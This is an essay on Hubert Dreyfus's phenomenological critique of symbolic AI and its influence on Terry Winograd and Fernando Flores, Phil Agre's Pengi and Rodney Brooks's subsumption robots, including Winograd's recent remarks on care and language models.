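# Hubert Dreyfus's influence on situated and embodied AI research

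## What did Dreyfus say AI was missing?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued, from the 1960s onwards, that nobody could build human intelligence out of stored facts and explicit rules. He was criticising symbolic AI, later nicknamed GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"), which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by rules. He drew mainly on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who worked in phenomenology, a school of philosophy that starts by closely describing how people experience the world. Most AI researchers at first dismissed him. From the 1980s, some took up parts of his criticism and tried to build systems that depended less on an inner model of the world and more on an agent's interaction with its surroundings. This work is called situated and embodied AI. Some of it may resemble Dreyfus's ideas without having come from them.

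### From RAND to *What Computers Can't Do*

In the early 1960s Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001) recounts that students there told Dreyfus the computer had made his theories of knowledge and perception obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess the AI work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon had written some of the first programs to prove theorems in logic and play chess, and in 1957 Simon had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

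Dreyfus criticized AI research in a talk at RAND in August 1964, and RAND released the written version the next year over Newell and Simon's objections. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) described a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the title, Dreyfus compared researchers to alchemists for expecting the early success to continue. He made his full philosophical argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972).

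The book opens by tracing AI back to rationalist philosophy. Plato held that a person who cannot state what he knows in explicit definitions does not know it, so a cook who works by taste has no knowledge. Thomas Hobbes called reason "nothing but reckoning". Leibniz hoped to assign every concept a number, so that people could settle their disputes by calculation. Dreyfus argued that the digital computer made it possible to put this tradition into practice, and that AI researchers had turned it into a research programme without noticing. Newell and Simon later took a position that fits this description rather well, proposing that a physical symbol system, meaning any device that manipulates symbols by formal rules, "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus compared this hypothesis with the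 young Ludwig Wittgenstein's picture of the world as a totality of independent atomic facts, which the mind mirrors. They concluded that Newell and Simon had turned Wittgenstein's vision into an empirical claim.

Tracing the idea's history does not refute it, because an old idea can still be right. Dreyfus traced it to show that researchers were treating a hypothesis as an axiom, but he still needed reasons to think the hypothesis was false.

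### Meaning, skill and the regress of rules

Dreyfus held that significance is holistic, meaning that a thing has its meaning only within a whole context of activity. A symbolic program works on separate facts, each of which has to mean the same thing wherever it appears, and Dreyfus denied that human situations can be divided into such facts. To recognise something as a chair, he wrote, is to understand how it relates to other objects and to people, including the shape of the human body, the institution of furniture and the inevitability of fatigue. None of these makes sense on its own either. He found a sharper example in the work of John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who proposed to write "I am at home" as a fact in a formal language. Being at home does not depend only on where the body is. A person can be at home while standing in the backyard, and can stand inside a house he owns without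 being at home because he has not yet moved his furniture in.

Another reason concerns the difference between knowing that and knowing how. Knowing that is knowledge a person can state, for instance that a car has to slow down for a sharp bend. Knowing how is a skill, such as the ability to drive round the bend. Leibniz thought the unwritten skills of the trades were at bottom "just another theory" that could be written down, and the builders of symbolic AI needed something similar to be true. Dreyfus thought skill came first. The University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus* summarizes his central idea as "knowing how comes before knowing that".

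Dreyfus used a regress argument against the possible defence of symbolic AI that context and skill are just more facts and rules, which programmers should add. He later pressed the argument with an example from Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT. In 1974 Minsky proposed organising a machine's knowledge in "frames", data structures that each hold the typical features of a familiar situation. A birthday-party frame has slots for guests, presents, cake and games. When that frame is active, the machine can treat a wrapped box as relevant and ignore the wallpaper.

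But the machine first has to recognize that it is at a birthday party. Detecting candles is not enough to select the right frame, because candles also appear in churches, in restaurants and during power cuts, and the machine would need to know what kind of candles these are. It cannot check every other feature of the room, because the list is endless. It needs a broader frame, perhaps for social gatherings, to direct it to what people are wearing and doing rather than to the number of insects in the room. But it also has to select that broader frame from all those in its memory, using features that are just as numerous and ambiguous, so rules for finding the relevant facts need further rules for finding the relevant rules.

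Dreyfus had worked out the general argument in 1972, before Minsky published the proposal about frames, and had tried to rule out the ways to stop the regress. One was to find a few features with the same meaning in every context, but researchers had appealed to context because they could find no such features. Another was to start with an ultimate context that contains all the others. That context would be human life itself, which people take for granted simply by being human, rather than recognise by its features.

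People seem to avoid the problem by treating the present situation as a continuation of the last one and carrying over a sense of what matters. But that doesn't explain how the series of situations begins. Babies may start with built-in responses to nipples and smiles, and Dreyfus allowed that giving a computer such reflexes and letting it learn "might be a way out". He added that nobody in AI was trying this, and that he could not see how fixed responses would ever become flexible. He concluded that an intelligence has facts to interpret only if it is already in a situation.

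Philosophers often discuss this difficulty as the frame problem. The term is unrelated to Minsky's frames and originally had a narrower meaning. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969 for a puzzle in logic. Suppose a program describes a room in logical sentences and has to infer what follows when a robot moves a block. An axiom giving the block's new position does not imply that its colour stays the same or that the door stays shut, so the programmer has to add an axiom for nearly every pairing of an action with a property it does not change. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that comes to almost 100,000 extra axioms.

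Logicians have since found compact ways to write down which facts an action leaves unchanged. These do not solve the frame problem in its broad sense, which is how a machine finds what is relevant in a changing situation without checking everything it knows. The broad problem is the one that matters for Dreyfus, and the philosopher Michael Wheeler later put it at the centre of his reconstruction of Dreyfus's argument.

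### The hammer and the skilled driver

People do not normally get lost in the regress, and Dreyfus thought Heidegger had explained why. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger used the example of a hammer to distinguish three ways in which people encounter things. A carpenter at work encounters the hammer as ready-to-hand, as something for driving nails, without having to observe it and infer its purpose. He hardly notices it while the work goes smoothly. It makes sense as a hammer only together with nails, boards and the house he is building. If the head comes loose, or the hammer is missing or too heavy, it becomes unready-to-hand, and he notices it as an obstacle to the work. If he then stops work and examines it as a piece of wood and iron of a certain weight, it is present-at-hand, an object with properties.

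A programmer who describes a hammer to a computer starts with the present-at-hand object and adds its function as one more property. Dreyfus thought this order was backwards. Brey gives the example of a carpenter who, when threatened by an intruder, may immediately see his hammer as a weapon. A programmer could add that use to the list, and then the conditions under which it applies, but this would restart the regress. On Heidegger's view, the carpenter needs no list because he encounters the hammer from within a situation that already matters to him.

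Heidegger said little about the body, so Dreyfus drew on Merleau-Ponty and on his own idea of skillful coping, which is practised activity that responds directly to a situation without deliberation. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) describes five stages in which a learner driver acquires this skill. The novice shifts to second gear when the speedometer needle points to ten miles an hour, a rule that anyone can apply without experience. The advanced beginner shifts up when the engine sounds as if it is racing, and has to learn that sound from examples because it can't be adequately described. The competent driver faces more possibly relevant details than he can handle, so he picks a plan, ignores whatever falls outside it, and feels responsible when it goes wrong. The proficient driver, nearing a curve in the rain, sees immediately that he is going too fast, but still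 has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. The expert slows the car in the right way without having to decide.

On this account, the expert has learned to distinguish a very large number of situations (Dreyfus cites an estimate of 50,000 types of position for a chess master), and each draws a response from him without his running through the novice's rules, even at high speed. Dreyfus called these pulls solicitations. To a skilled driver, for example, a bend looks like something to slow down for. This skill develops through a loop that Merleau-Ponty called the "intentional arc". Experience changes how a situation looks to the learner, which calls for a more refined response, and when the response works badly, the learner discriminates more finely next time. What the driver has learned is present in how the road looks to him, so Dreyfus concluded that neither learning nor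 skilled action requires representations, which are inner states that stand for things in the world and guide thought or action.

Brey complains that Dreyfus never quite settled whether intelligence is spread through the whole body or merely needs a body to develop. People who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason abstractly, which counts against the first view. Brey thinks Dreyfus leaned towards the view that abstract thought grows out of skills of perceiving, moving and handling objects.

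### Papert's reply

The MIT group responded early and angrily. In January 1968, Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked closely with Minsky, criticized Dreyfus's articles in a long draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert (1968) called the discussion irresponsible and its facts "almost always wrong". Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play "even amateur chess". Papert arranged for him to play Richard Greenblatt's program at MIT, and the program beat him soundly.

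In the RAND paper, Dreyfus argued that the meaning of each word depends on its context, and the context on its words, so a computer would have to fix the meaning of every word before it could fix any. Papert made his best point in reply, using the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Here x depends on y and y on x, but a schoolchild can work out that x is 100 and y is 1. Mutual dependence doesn't make a problem unsolvable, and programs could already handle it. Adolfo Guzman's, for example, identified solid objects in line drawings by combining local features that were each ambiguous alone. Papert called Dreyfus's mistake the "unthinkable fallacy", which means declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how to carry it out.

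Papert also had an effective reply to Dreyfus's racetrack example. Dreyfus had said that a machine betting on horses must leave out some facts that could be decisive, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and so would sometimes do worse than an intelligent human. Papert answered that any other human would sometimes do worse too. He also distrusted Dreyfus's whole appeal to experience, remarking that his own view of a clear blue sky contained no sign of the discrete mosaic of his retina. That objection also applies to Dreyfus's later account of expertise, since a driver's brain may apply rules that the driver is unaware of.

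The equations dispose of the circle, but I doubt they dispose of the regress.

The equations resolve the circle but do less against the regress, which concerns how x and y were picked out of everything else in the world. Whoever wrote the equations had already made that choice. By 1972 Dreyfus was putting more weight on the regress. He now granted that techniques such as hash coding, which Papert had accused him of ignoring, might one day let a machine find the right items in a vast store of facts. But he maintained that the difficulty was recognising the situation that made those items the right ones. Papert conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem and denied only that Dreyfus had shed any light on it.

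Events have favoured Papert over Dreyfus on the prospects of digital computers. Papert objected that Dreyfus was generalising from the "puny machines" of the first decade. Dreyfus had argued in his RAND paper that significant progress in areas such as translation and chess would have to wait for computers of "an entirely different sort". Digital computers have since beaten the world chess champion and can translate everyday prose fluently. The translation systems learn from examples rather than hand-written rules, so Dreyfus's case against symbolic AI has lasted better than his case against the digital computer.

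### A diagnosis without a design

Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an intelligent artificial agent with a body, given components sufficiently like those of a human being, but he had no plan for one. He wrote in 1972 that his alternative could not be a rival scientific explanation, because the tradition he was attacking already determined what would count as an explanation. He instead offered a description of human activity, which he admitted was "vaguer and less experimental" than the theories he wanted it to replace.

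Thirty years later, Dreyfus could at least point to a mechanism, the simulated neural network. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the network's simple units, so past experience shapes its response to a new input even though it stores no particular memory. But he argued that everything resembles everything else in indefinitely many ways, and that a network will acquire human skills only if it treats as similar the things that people treat as similar. He did not say how to build such a network. Others took on that work, including Terry Winograd, who changed course after contact with Dreyfus's ideas, and researchers at MIT, where Dreyfus returned to give a talk in 1986.

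## How did Dreyfus change Terry Winograd's work, and what did Winograd and Flores add?

Terry Winograd wrote one of the most admired programs in symbolic AI, but within about fifteen years he had published a book arguing that the program's approach could not produce intelligence. Dreyfus did much to change his mind. The book also owes much to Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, and its proposals for designing software go well beyond anything Dreyfus wrote.

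### SHRDLU and KRL

Winograd wrote SHRDLU at MIT between 1968 and 1970. A user typed English sentences on a teletype, and the program replied and moved coloured blocks and pyramids around a simulated table. When told to pick up a big red block, it parsed the sentence, searched its record of the table for a matching object, and worked out the moves, first clearing away anything on top of the block. It could also resolve pronouns. In an exchange reprinted in strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017), the user tells the program to find a block taller than the one it is holding and "put it into the box". The program replies that it takes "it" to mean the taller block.

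SHRDLU could do this because it had a complete description of a very small world. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert called such domains micro-worlds, and expected that a computer with enough memory and processing power could eventually master many of them. Dreyfus replied that a micro-world leaves out the hard part, which is working out what is relevant, because the programmer decides beforehand which few features could possibly be relevant (Dreyfus 2007, *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*). He added that nobody managed to extend the technique to common sense. Minsky had originally suggested that Winograd work on children's stories, which Minsky thought were simpler than stories for adults, but Winograd doubted this and chose blocks. Dreyfus later used the failure of AI programs to understand such stories as evidence against the whole approach. Winograd now accepts the criticism that SHRDLU was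 too narrow to count as intelligent.

Winograd moved to Stanford in 1973 and also worked at PARC, Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. There he and Daniel Bobrow designed KRL, a "knowledge representation language" for storing what a program knows in a form closer to human memory. Like Minsky's frames, KRL described a new thing by comparing it with stored prototypes. The work went badly, partly because the computers of the time were too slow. But faster machines would not have answered Dreyfus's regress argument, which applies to prototypes as much as to frames.

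### The Berkeley lunches

In 1976 Winograd met Flores, and the two began going to informal lunches at Berkeley led by Dreyfus and the philosopher John Searle. Winograd and Bobrow published their overview of KRL, a language for representing knowledge, in 1977, so Winograd was hearing the case against representation at about the time he was designing KRL. He did not return to that kind of work. Dreyfus later pointed out that Winograd was teaching Heidegger in his computer science courses at Stanford.

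In a 1989 talk, published in French as *Heidegger et la conception des systèmes informatiques* (1993), Winograd said that computer scientists knew Heidegger almost exclusively through Dreyfus's interpretations, which had profoundly influenced his own work. In a 2000 foreword, he wrote that his conversations with Dreyfus had influenced his "complete shift of research direction" away from AI.

But he told the story differently that February in *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* (Vendelø, 2002). Asked how he had come to study human–computer interaction, Winograd did not mention Dreyfus. He said that he had always been doing it without realising. His language programs were meant both to model human language and to make computers easier to use, and he came to see that using ordinary language was not necessarily the way to make them easier to use. He also had a professional reason. For about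 five years he had been writing a kind of philosophy without being a philosopher, which gave graduate students in computer science nothing concrete to work on. The two accounts are compatible, because Dreyfus gave him reasons to stop trying to copy human intelligence but did not supply the field he moved into.

Flores was a minister in Salvador Allende's government and spent three years in prison after the coup of 1973, where he read philosophy that friends and family smuggled in. Amnesty International took up his case, and two Stanford professors created a research post for him because Chile would release him only if he had a job abroad. Winograd learned from the Chilean biologist Francisco Varela that Flores was in the same department. Flores soon left for a doctorate at Berkeley, where he studied with Dreyfus and Searle. Winograd sat on his committee, though Winograd says Flores was clearly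 the one leading. Flores later wrote *Disclosing New Worlds* (1997) with Dreyfus and Charles Spinosa. He already knew phenomenology well when he reached California, so Dreyfus cannot have been the only source of the Heidegger in his work with Winograd.

### The argument of *Understanding Computers and Cognition*

*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986) grew over ten years from a paper that Winograd and Flores began together. They start with what they call the rationalistic tradition. On this view, a person facing a problem describes the situation as objects with definite properties, finds general rules that apply to them, and draws logical conclusions about what to do. Winograd and Flores criticize the assumption that all thinking works this way.

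Its first alternative comes from Heidegger and is the part closest to Dreyfus. Winograd and Flores ask the reader to imagine chairing a meeting that has become heated. The chair cannot stop to analyse the situation, because staying silent would also affect what happens. He cannot reliably predict the results of speaking either, and any description he gives of the meeting is one interpretation among several. He has to act from a background of habits and assumptions that he cannot fully state. He notices some of that background only in a breakdown, their word for an interruption of smooth activity, such as when the head of a carpenter's hammer comes loose.

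Hans-Georg Gadamer, a student of Heidegger who wrote about the interpretation of texts, similarly argued that readers always understand a text from within a tradition that has shaped their expectations, so they cannot set aside all their assumptions before interpreting it. Winograd and Flores apply this to ordinary speech with a joke in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told that there is, in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless, because what counts as water depends on whether the person asking is thirsty or worried about damp, not just on the dictionary definition.

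The biology came from Humberto Maturana, who had sent books to Flores in prison. Maturana had worked on a study of frogs' eyes, which found nerve fibres that respond strongly to small, dark, moving spots. He argued that nothing inside the frog needs to stand for a fly. A moving spot triggers a change in the frog's nervous system, whose structure has been shaped by the animal's history of interaction. An observer who says that the frog has a representation of a fly is describing the relation between frog and fly from outside. This gave Winograd and Flores a case against representation that, unlike Dreyfus's, did not depend on describing human experience. *strategy+business* credits the Berkeley lunches with persuading Winograd that cognition is a biological phenomenon, but the book's detailed argument for that view is Maturana's.

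Winograd and Flores took their account of language from J. L. Austin and Searle, who studied speech acts, the things people do by speaking. A person who says "I'll be there at six" is making a promise, and others may hold him to it. Winograd explains that Flores added this to Heidegger because he thought Heidegger had described people's dealings with equipment in detail but had no comparably precise account of their dealings with one another. The combination is rather surprising, because Searle's orderly classification of speech acts belongs to a style of philosophy that Heidegger's followers usually distrust. Flores called the two traditions apparently conflicting.

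Winograd and Flores then apply these ideas to AI. A programmer has to choose in advance which objects and properties a program will represent, and the program cannot take into account what that choice left out. They call this its blindness. A person who meets a breakdown can find a new way to look at the situation, whereas the program can only search among the descriptions it already has. They also make an argument about commitment that Dreyfus had not made. Understanding language partly means taking on obligations by speaking, and they see no sense in which a computer can be answerable for a promise. They conclude that "one cannot construct machines that either exhibit or successfully model intelligent behavior".

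That conclusion is stronger than the argument from blindness can support. The argument works best against programs like SHRDLU, whose programmer wrote down every category. It might not apply to a system that learns its own distinctions from data. A machine that can't make a binding promise could also still behave intelligently. Winograd told Vendelø that thinking is "purely a mechanical process", but he rejected the idea that when a person thinks of a dog, something like a computer's symbol for "dog" becomes active in the brain.

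### From criticism to design

Winograd and Flores took much of the philosophy Dreyfus had used to examine what computers could not do, and used it to ask what people do and how computers could help them do it. In the preface, they explain that this is a philosophical question because tools change how people work and eventually how they understand themselves, so "in designing tools we are designing ways of being".

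Winograd and Flores also give practical advice to designers. A computer system should let people attend to their work, just as a driver thinks about going round a corner and hardly notices the steering wheel. Designers cannot prevent every breakdown, so they should anticipate where breakdowns will occur and give users something to do about them. For example, a person whose email fails to arrive needs to know whether to try again later, and should not have to learn how mail servers work.

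Their most original proposal was about office work. Flores argued that an organisation is fundamentally a network of commitments, which people make and fulfil by talking. He and Winograd analysed a common pattern that they called a conversation for action. Suppose a manager, Ana, asks Ben to send her the March sales figures by Friday. Her request specifies what would satisfy her and when. Ben can promise to do it, decline, or make a counter-offer, such as sending them on Monday. If he promises, he now has a commitment to Ana. When he has sent the figures, he reports that the job is finished, but Ana still has to accept the work. If she finds that the figures are for February, she says so, and Ben's promise is still open. Along the way, Ana can also cancel the request, or Ben can withdraw his promise. In the book, they draw the pattern as a diagram of nine states connected by speech acts.

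Winograd took a year's leave to help Flores start a company, Action Technologies, which put this diagram into a program called The Coordinator. Senders first labelled each message, for instance as a request or an offer. The recipient of a request then chose from the replies the diagram allowed. The program tracked dates and open conversations, so Ben could look up everything he had promised and Ana could see what others owed her. SHRDLU had needed to work out what the user meant, but The Coordinator left that to the people writing and reading the messages, and stored only the type of act and its place in the conversation. By Winograd's account, the program had more than ten thousand users at the end of the 1980s. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, called it "a real eye-opener", and it influenced later products for group work such as Lotus Notes.

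Heidegger had no such diagram. The diagram is also hard to reconcile with Dreyfus's account of skillful coping, because experienced office workers using The Coordinator had to classify what they were saying before they could say it. Flores regarded this as an advantage. He thought people at work make commitments all day without noticing and then fail to keep them, so a tool that makes commitments visible helps them act together.

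### Suchman's objection

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who also worked at Xerox PARC, had argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that people use plans as resources while they improvise and do not simply carry them out. In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1994), she objected that The Coordinator imposes a fixed vocabulary on people whose meaning normally emerges as they talk. A colleague who says "it would be good to see those figures" may be hinting, complaining or asking, and may prefer to leave that open until she hears the reply, but the software makes her decide beforehand. Once her intentions are recorded in standard categories, managers can also monitor them. Suchman therefore saw the system as a means of disciplining workers, whatever its designers intended.

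Winograd replied in the same year. He agreed that categories have political effects, but argued that large organisations cannot coordinate work without some shared, explicit ones. A few people who see one another daily can rely on informal understanding, but a company with thousands of employees needs standard records, as it does for its accounts. He thought the important questions were who designs the categories and whether they fit the work, and that the people who would have to live with them should help design them.

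Winograd's reply to Suchman is reasonable about organisations in general, but in it he concedes a good deal about The Coordinator. Flores had described the program's basic distinctions as universal, and he held that theory could come before any empirical study of an office. In a 1981 paper, he and a co-author rejected the belief that designers should model a system on what users want, arguing that users do not choose the structure of their interactions. Scandinavian designers, some of whom also drew on Heidegger, were meanwhile taking the opposite approach. In the UTOPIA project, researchers developed page-making tools with the Swedish graphic workers' union and worked out the requirements as the workers tried mock-ups. Winograd's reply is closer to their practice than to Flores's theory.

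The charge was still current in 2024, when Evgeny Morozov reported in a Boston Review essay the complaint that The Coordinator strengthened hierarchical control. He adds that the software still treated human activity as the pursuit of defined goals. He also recalls that in a 1987 talk Winograd compared AI's treatment of the mind with bureaucracy's treatment of social life, a comparison that critics could also have applied to The Coordinator. Suchman and Winograd have remained on good enough terms to discuss the dispute in public. Stanford HAI's *Generative Frictions* (2025), the announcement of their conversation that October, presents the dispute as productive for research on computer-supported cooperative work.

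### Language models and care

In the 2000 interview, Winograd correctly predicted that computers would use statistics and processing power to do more and more tasks once thought to need deep understanding. He also expected that real progress towards intelligence would have to come from biology rather than further computer development. Large language models have made that view much harder to defend. They learn from text instead of following a programmer's list of categories, and they can converse about almost any subject, whereas SHRDLU could converse only about blocks.

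Winograd has since returned to the 1986 argument and changed its emphasis. In "Machines of Caring Grace", his December 2024 reply to Morozov in *Boston Review*, and again in a talk at Berkeley in spring 2025, he quoted the philosopher John Haugeland, a former student of Dreyfus, as saying that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". One attendee, writing in the newsletter sendfull, concluded from the talk that designers should put care before efficiency and build systems that support human relationships. SSIR's *How Do We Stay Human in the Age of AI?* (2025), the summary of a session Winograd gave that May, describes today's AI as remarkably successful but its methods as still disconnected from human concerns and meaning.

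The change is clearest in his slides for a talk that October. *What's up with AI* (Winograd, 2025) lists ten familiar candidates for the difference between humans and computers, including consciousness, understanding and autonomy, and then adds care. Winograd takes his account of care from *Care at the Edge of Automation* (2025), by B. Scot Rousse and David Spivak of the Topos Institute. Care is Heidegger's term for the way people find themselves already involved with things that matter to them, before they reflect on their values. A parent raising a child, for example, does not begin with a list of aims and then look for the best way to achieve them.

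This claim is easier to defend than the one in the 1986 book, because it does not predict that machines will fail at any particular task. It is also harder to test. If a language model can give a grieving person the same advice as a good friend, its lack of care will not show in the words. Winograd answers that it still matters who takes responsibility. According to the abstract of a Stanford talk that Jellinek (2026) circulated, language models have "no real understanding or intention", and they can be useful as long as humans provide the "foundation of care". The second point does not depend on the first, since people may have good reason to keep responsibility for a decision even when a machine understands it.

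Winograd applies the idea to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. He thinks it naive to assume that there are general human values that someone could write down and a machine could optimise. Dreyfus had made a similar objection to symbolic AI, following Heidegger's warning that values added to a description of the world are only more meaningless facts. Winograd instead favours guardrails, which developers can add one at a time to prevent particular kinds of response, without first agreeing on everything people care about.

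## What did Phil Agre and Rodney Brooks owe to Dreyfus?

In March 1986 Dreyfus went back to MIT's AI Lab to give a talk called "Why AI Researchers Should Study *Being and Time*". Several graduate students had invited him, and Dreyfus recalls that the lab's new director, Patrick Winston, at least allowed the invitation, a change from Minsky's attitude towards him. Winograd later called it ironic that the lab, after its early hostility, had become a cradle of "Heideggerian AI".

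Dreyfus applied that label to two researchers there. Phil Agre, a graduate student, read Heidegger and said he was drawing on him, while Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots, said he was not. Dreyfus begins his account of both men with the talk, but Agre's recollections and the dates of Brooks's papers suggest that both were already working on their alternatives when Dreyfus gave it.

### Agre's notebooks

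Agre spent his first years at MIT unable to find an original thesis topic, because every idea led him back to a technique that somebody had already tried. Agre (1997) recalls in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* that he found a way out by keeping a notebook. He was interested in planning, which in AI usually meant constructing a sequence of steps and then carrying it out. He wanted real-life examples, so he wrote down in detail what happened when he washed the dishes or took out the rubbish. He called small, recurring troubles, such as cutlery sliding into the waste disposal unit, "hassles", and once he had the word he began to notice them in other activities.

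Agre wrote about everyday life regularly for a couple of years, using a method he worked out with a fellow student, David Chapman. The more he wrote, the less everyday life looked like planning. He concluded that AI should start from routine dealings with a familiar world rather than from problem-solving inside a mind, and he called this view interactionism.

By then Agre could explain his ideas only to a few patient friends, so he went looking for a vocabulary among people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI, including Dreyfus and Lucy Suchman. They started him on *Being and Time* and on *Studies in Ethnomethodology* by Harold Garfinkel, a sociologist who examined how people make sense of ordinary activities as they carry them out. Agre found both books impenetrable because he was reading them as specifications for a machine. He made progress when he stopped translating them and learned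 their language on its own terms. He also adopted the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea of looking for what two opposing schools have in common, and applied it to behaviourism and the cognitive psychology that had replaced it.

In Dreyfus's simpler account, Agre's kind of AI grew out of the 1986 talk and the lively discussion that followed, and took the form of a program called Pengi. Agre instead traces the technical ideas in his programs to the notebooks, and he says that Chapman wrote Pengi, with some late help from him. The talk may still have helped, since Agre and Chapman published their paper on Pengi in 1987 and Agre does not say when he first came into contact with Dreyfus. Heidegger's influence is easier to document. In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), Agre described his main proposal about representation as a "rough analogy" with Heidegger's distinction between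 the ready-to-hand and the present-at-hand.

### How Pengi plays

Pengi plays a video game called Pengo, in which the player controls a penguin in a maze of ice blocks and deadly bees. The penguin can kill a bee by kicking a block into it. It can also kick the electric fence around the maze while a bee is touching the fence, which stuns the bee long enough for the penguin to walk over it.

Pengi uses deictic representations, which pick out a thing by its role in what the agent is doing. Masís (2014), in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, gives "the-bee-I-am-attacking" as one of Pengi's. Linguists call words such as "this" and "here" deictic because what they refer to depends on who is speaking and where. A conventional planning program might instead give every bee and block a name, such as BEE-21, record their positions and search for a sequence of moves, but the bees would probably have moved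 before it finished.

When the penguin is next to an ice block and a bee is in line on the far side, Pengi's simulated vision picks out the block as "the block next to me" and the bee as "the bee on the other side of this block". A rule connects that arrangement with kicking, so the penguin kicks. If the bee moves out of line first, nothing on the screen fits the second description and the rule does not apply. Pengi then responds to the new arrangement without repairing a plan. If a different bee comes into line, the same rule applies, because it does not depend on which bee it is.

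Agre did not think this made Pengi intelligent. He wrote that the program "does not understand what it is doing" and that no computer had ever done so to any significant degree.

### A dead end?

Pengi changed Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger. He had thought of the ready-to-hand as a class of things, equipment. Pengi treats a block purely as something to kick, and when Dreyfus reread Agre's work he decided that for Heidegger, too, the ready-to-hand is "not a what but a for-what". A hammer lying in a drawer is still equipment, but nobody is responding to it as something to hammer with, so Dreyfus now doubted that it was ready-to-hand. Dreyfus admitted that Agre had in a way understood this better than he had.

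Dreyfus nevertheless called Agre's project a dead end. Pengi applies a fixed rule in a situation its programmers defined and, unlike Dreyfus's skilled driver, does not learn from the result. Its programmers also chose a world in which only a few kinds of things could matter. Dreyfus concluded that Agre had avoided the frame problem rather than solved it.

Agre was disappointed for other reasons. Pengi looks down on the whole maze, as if from infinitely far away, and moves the penguin from there. It has no body and so no real location, and any part of the screen might matter at any time. The game is also partly random, so Pengi can't rely on things staying where it left them, as a cook can with cutlery in a drawer. It can keep track of a particular bee only by following it across the screen. Agre thought this was uncomfortably close to giving the bee a name, and he concluded that Pengi "did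 not provide the clear-cut alternative that we had hoped".

His complaint that everything was potentially relevant and Dreyfus's complaint that the programmers had settled relevance beforehand can both be true. The programmers had decided that bees and blocks were the kinds of thing that could matter, but Pengi still had to work to find out which of them mattered at that moment. A better body might have made that work easier, but it would not have enabled the program to recognize a new kind of thing, which is what Dreyfus wanted.

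Agre and Winograd also argued in print about how new their alternatives were. By Agre's account, each said the other's technical ideas were less original than the rhetoric around them. Agre came to think they were both right, because researchers who set out to break with AI still rely on techniques and habits they learned from it, and colleagues can describe almost any new program as one that has knowledge and executes plans. He thought this discredited neither project, because the philosophical criticism that came with the programs was itself a contribution.

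Agre developed this thought into what he called a critical technical practice, in which a researcher keeps building systems but treats a stubborn technical difficulty as a possible symptom of a mistaken assumption. This is his clearest departure from Dreyfus, who had taken AI's troubles as evidence that the whole research programme was degenerating. Agre wrote that when a critic's prediction of failure comes true, researchers should use the failure to make a better-informed attempt rather than conclude that AI has been refuted once and for all. He also admitted that he had caused bad will by forcing Heidegger on colleagues.

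Masís doubts that anyone could program what Agre took from Heidegger. For Heidegger, people partly make themselves what they are, so a programmer has no finished set of properties to copy. Masís also thinks that Agre followed Dreyfus in reducing *Being and Time* to a study of practical routines. Heidegger protested that he had never meant to locate the essence of man in knowing how to handle knives and forks or use the tram. This is a serious objection to Agre's reading of Heidegger, but a weaker one to Pengi, which Agre offered as a model of routine activity and not of human existence.

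The paper on Pengi was still widely cited. Agre suspected this was partly because the US military had become interested in autonomous battlefield robots and was looking for programs that could react to changing surroundings.

### Brooks's layers

Brooks began with the practical problem that robots were too slow. Shakey, a robot built at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s, sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through the model and then moved. Brooks (1991) writes in *Intelligence Without Reason* that Shakey and its successors ran "excruciatingly slowly", even with the most powerful computers available and in largely static rooms prepared for them. Perception and model-building took up most of the computing time.

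Brooks's alternative was the subsumption architecture. The designer builds a robot's control system in layers, each of which links sensing to action without a central model. On Brooks's first robot, Allen, the bottom layer kept the robot away from obstacles, the next made it wander, and the third made it head for distant places. Once a layer worked, Brooks left it alone and added another on top. A higher layer could override signals in a lower one, but the lower one kept running, so Allen still avoided people while heading for the far side of a room.

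The robot Herbert took this further. It wandered around the laboratory's offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. *HERBERT* (Brooks, Connell and Ning, 1988) describes it as completely autonomous, with an onboard parallel processor. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) explains how Herbert collected the cans without its behaviours sending messages to one another. Each behaviour received sensor readings, and a separate network selected which one controlled the motors.

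When Herbert's laser system detected the shape of a can, it steered the robot until the arm was lined up with it, but sent the arm no information about the can. The behaviours controlling the arm monitored the wheels and began to move the arm when the wheels stopped. Sensors on the hand then found the can and guided the two fingers to either side of it. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made them close, and the arm pulled back once they had closed on something. Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it at any moment, even if it had not been searching for one, because the fingers closed on whatever broke the beam.

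Each step left the robot or the can in a position that triggered the next, so Herbert did not need an internal record of its progress. Brooks summed up the principle as "the world is its own best model", because it is always up to date and contains every detail.

### The talk and the memo

Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that the meaningful objects people live among are "not a model of the world stored in our mind or brain" but the world itself, and he repeated this in his talk at MIT. He then says that, in the same year as the talk, Brooks published a paper describing a robot that used the world as its own representation. A reader could easily conclude that Brooks got the idea from the talk.

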